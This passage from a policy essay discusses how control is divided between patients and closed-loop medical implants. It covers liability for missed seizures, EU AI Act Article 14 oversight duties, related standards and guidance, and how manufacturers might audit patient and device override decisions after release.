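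Blame can also discourage people from using a veto that works. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may accept an output they know is wrong because they can't explain their doubts well enough. A patient who expects a lawyer to read her log might allow a pulse she feels sure is unnecessary.

In some health services, nobody checks the machine's decision. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software can classify a chest X-ray without a radiologist. Patients aren't told that an AI has read the X-ray, and they have no formal way to ask for a human check. Brown and Yamoah point out that whoever makes a decision is usually accountable for it, so it becomes unclear who is accountable when no clinician reviews the result. They want it to be a basic requirement that a human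 can override such systems.

Patients should be able to ask for that check. But these programmes use software because radiologists are scarce, and one clinician who has to approve hundreds of X-rays a day would not have time to judge when to overrule the software. A health service that adds human review needs to work out how many cases a reviewer can examine properly, and who will examine the rest.

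### When an implant misses a seizure

Kellmeyer and colleagues ask who would be taken to court if a device failed to predict and interrupt a seizure and someone was hurt. They list the patient, the programmer, the company and the regulator, and worry that responsibility could be divided among so many parties that nobody is accountable. Considering each party's duties separately makes responsibility easier to assign.

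Suppose the woman is cycling to work with no red light showing. Her implant misses a seizure, and she hits a pedestrian, who breaks a hip.

| Party | Main duties | What would suggest fault |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Follow advice about cycling, keep the implant working and report problems | Her doctor had told her not to cycle, or she had switched the implant off |
| Clinician | Explain how often the implant misses seizures, choose the settings and review the recordings | The recordings showed several missed seizures and the clinician did nothing |
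| Manufacturer | Test the implant properly, publish its error rates and investigate complaints | A software update made the implant miss more seizures, and the company didn't warn anyone |
| Regulator | Check the evidence before approval and follow up reports of harm | The regulator approved a claim the evidence didn't support, or overlooked a series of similar accidents |

One party's fault doesn't cancel another's. If the light had been red and the woman had ignored it, she would bear more responsibility, but that wouldn't reduce the responsibility of a manufacturer that had concealed a fault. Sterz and colleagues' account allows for this, since several people can meet its three conditions at once.

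It is also possible that nobody did anything wrong. A device that catches 69% of seizures misses 31% even when it works as its maker promised. The patient accepted that risk when she agreed to the implant, but the pedestrian didn't.

The pedestrian should be compensated even if no one was careless. Under EU product liability law, a manufacturer may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it took care, but a device that performs as described may not count as defective. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal approval of the highest-risk devices blocks many claims under state law. Insurance or a compensation fund could cover the remaining cases, and manufacturers should help pay for either because they profit from devices they know will sometimes fail.

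### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. These powers apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the law doesn't guarantee a stop button on every device.

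Article 14 doesn't say that the overseer should be the patient. MDCG (2025), the group that coordinates EU rules on medical devices, explains in a non-binding FAQ that the Act's term "deployer" excludes anyone using a system for a personal, non-professional activity. Device law's term "user" is broader and includes lay people. A hospital with an automated insulin pump is a deployer and can assign a nurse to oversee it. A woman with an implant at home is a user but apparently not a deployer. Her implant's manufacturer could still design it for her to oversee, but Article 14 doesn't require the manufacturer to choose her over her doctor.

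The Act also doesn't specify when a device may overrule a person. The closest passage is in its introductory text, which explains the law but doesn't create duties by itself. According to this passage, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, a system should, where appropriate, respond to its human operator and have built-in limits that the system itself can't override. A maximum level of stimulation would be one such limit. The passage restricts what the system may do to a person, but gives no test for when it may refuse that person's instructions.

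Sterz and colleagues examined the version that the European Parliament approved in 2024, and they call the list of powers in Article 14 a loose collection. They note that overseers must be able to interpret a system's output, but that the article doesn't mention the system's input. This omission is serious for an implant, because a patient can't tell from a red light whether an electrode has moved.

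The Act doesn't cover every closed-loop device. According to MDCG, an AI medical device is high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale. That includes devices in classes IIa, IIb and III, and EU law puts active implants in class III. But the Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs. A stimulator that fires at a fixed threshold may not meet that definition, although its user needs a stop control just as much.

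Article 14 won't apply to medical devices for some time. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, and the law firm CMS confirms that this includes medical devices. There are further exceptions:

- If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before that date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.
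- Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they are older models.
- The European Commission can limit specific duties, including those in Article 14, where device law already gives equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to say where.

A patient who receives an implant in 2029 could therefore get a model that is exempt from Article 14. The exemption also gives manufacturers a reason to leave a poorly designed veto unchanged, because a significant redesign would bring the whole device under the new rules. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* describes a reform of device law that the Commission proposed in December 2025 and that was still under debate in September 2026.

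### Guidance and standards outside the Act

The FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices is advice to manufacturers, so it gives nobody a legal right to override anything. It mainly covers whether the loop works safely and whether its operator, who may be the patient, can understand and manage it.

The international standard IEC 60601-1-10 covers how manufacturers analyse, design and test controllers that adjust treatment using measurements from the body. The IEC 60601 family of standards defines an operator as the person handling the equipment, who may be the patient. The family doesn't cover the implanted parts of active implants, which have their own standards. A manufacturer could therefore apply IEC 60601-1-10 to an insulin pump worn outside the body, but not to the implanted part of a seizure stimulator.

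UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It asks governments to protect freedom of thought, mental privacy and informed consent. Of the texts discussed in this section, it deals most directly with the person whose brain is involved, but consenting to a device is different from controlling each pulse it delivers.

| Text | Legal force | Who can override the device | When the device may overrule a person |
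|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, but not yet in force for medical devices | The people assigned to oversee it, usually professionals in a hospital | Not stated |
| FDA guidance | Advisory | The operator, who may be the patient | No general rule |
| IEC 60601-1-10 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | The operator, who may be the patient | Left to the manufacturer's risk analysis |
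| UNESCO recommendation | Not binding | The patient, through consent to the treatment as a whole | No general rule |

None of these texts guarantees a patient at home a veto over individual treatments. Her strongest legal protection is still the ordinary right to refuse medical treatment. That right lets her end the therapy, but it doesn't specify how long a prompt should stay on her screen.

### Checking the division of control after release

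Someone has to check whether the manufacturer's choices work for patients, because the rules leave so much to the manufacturer. The AI Act will help by requiring high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. MDCG says these records should help trace risks, including bias that nobody found before release.

A useful log would record overrides by both the patient and the device. When a patient stops a device, the log should show what the device had detected, what it was about to do, how long she had to respond and what happened next. When a device blocks a patient's request or acts against her wishes, the log should record what she asked for and whether she found another way to get it. It should also distinguish "approved" from "no answer", since no answer may only mean that her phone was in her bag.

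Reviewers then need to judge a random sample of these decisions. They should judge each decision using only the information available to the person or device at the time, before they look at the outcome. Otherwise they will tend to blame anyone whose reasonable choice ended badly.

The sample must include interventions the patient allowed as well as those she stopped. In the earlier calculation, about 95% of patients' stops were correct, but patients also stopped 8% of the pulses they needed, and the veto only broke even. A reviewer who looked only at the stops would probably be impressed, and wouldn't know what share of needed pulses patients had stopped.

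It can be hard to tell which pulses were needed. If a patient stops a pulse and has no seizure, the pulse was probably unnecessary, but if it goes ahead and she has no seizure, it may have worked or been unnecessary. If patients agree and the risk is low, which rules out defibrillators, the device could skip a small random share of pulses so that researchers can compare the results.

Small samples can be falsely reassuring. If patients stop 8% of needed pulses, a reviewer who examines 36 needed pulses has about a 5% chance of finding none that were stopped (0.92³⁶). With only ten, the chance is 43%.

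An acceptable average can also hide poor results for some groups, such as people who struggle to read the prompt or whose medication slows their responses. MDCG lists age, sex, ethnicity and medical condition among the characteristics that test data should represent. Reviewers should also check language, disability and whether the patient lives alone, because these affect how well someone can use a veto. A difference between groups that is based on only a few patients is a reason to collect more data before changing anyone's controls.

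The manufacturer should publish in advance which results would change how control is divided between patient and device. Otherwise it can explain away a bad result. Using the figures from the earlier calculation, it might commit to redesigning the prompt if patients wrongly stop more than 8% of needed pulses. If the redesign failed, it could offer a mode in which the device acts alone. If more pulses were needless than in the original trial, so that acting alone did more harm than good, the device would go back to asking or only warning. Repeated attempts to get around a refusal would trigger a review of the limit.

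Manufacturers shouldn't choose these thresholds alone, since they have a financial interest in the results. Kellmeyer and colleagues propose that patients, doctors, engineers, lawyers and members of the public work out rules for neurotechnology together. A smaller panel with the same mix of people could set the thresholds for one device and decide how much worse a missed pulse is than a needless one.

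A bad result for the group still wouldn't justify removing one patient's veto without her agreement. Her doctor should show her the findings, along with her own record if it contains enough cases to be informative, and ask whether she wants to change modes. A major software update should restart the review, because the earlier results apply to the old software.
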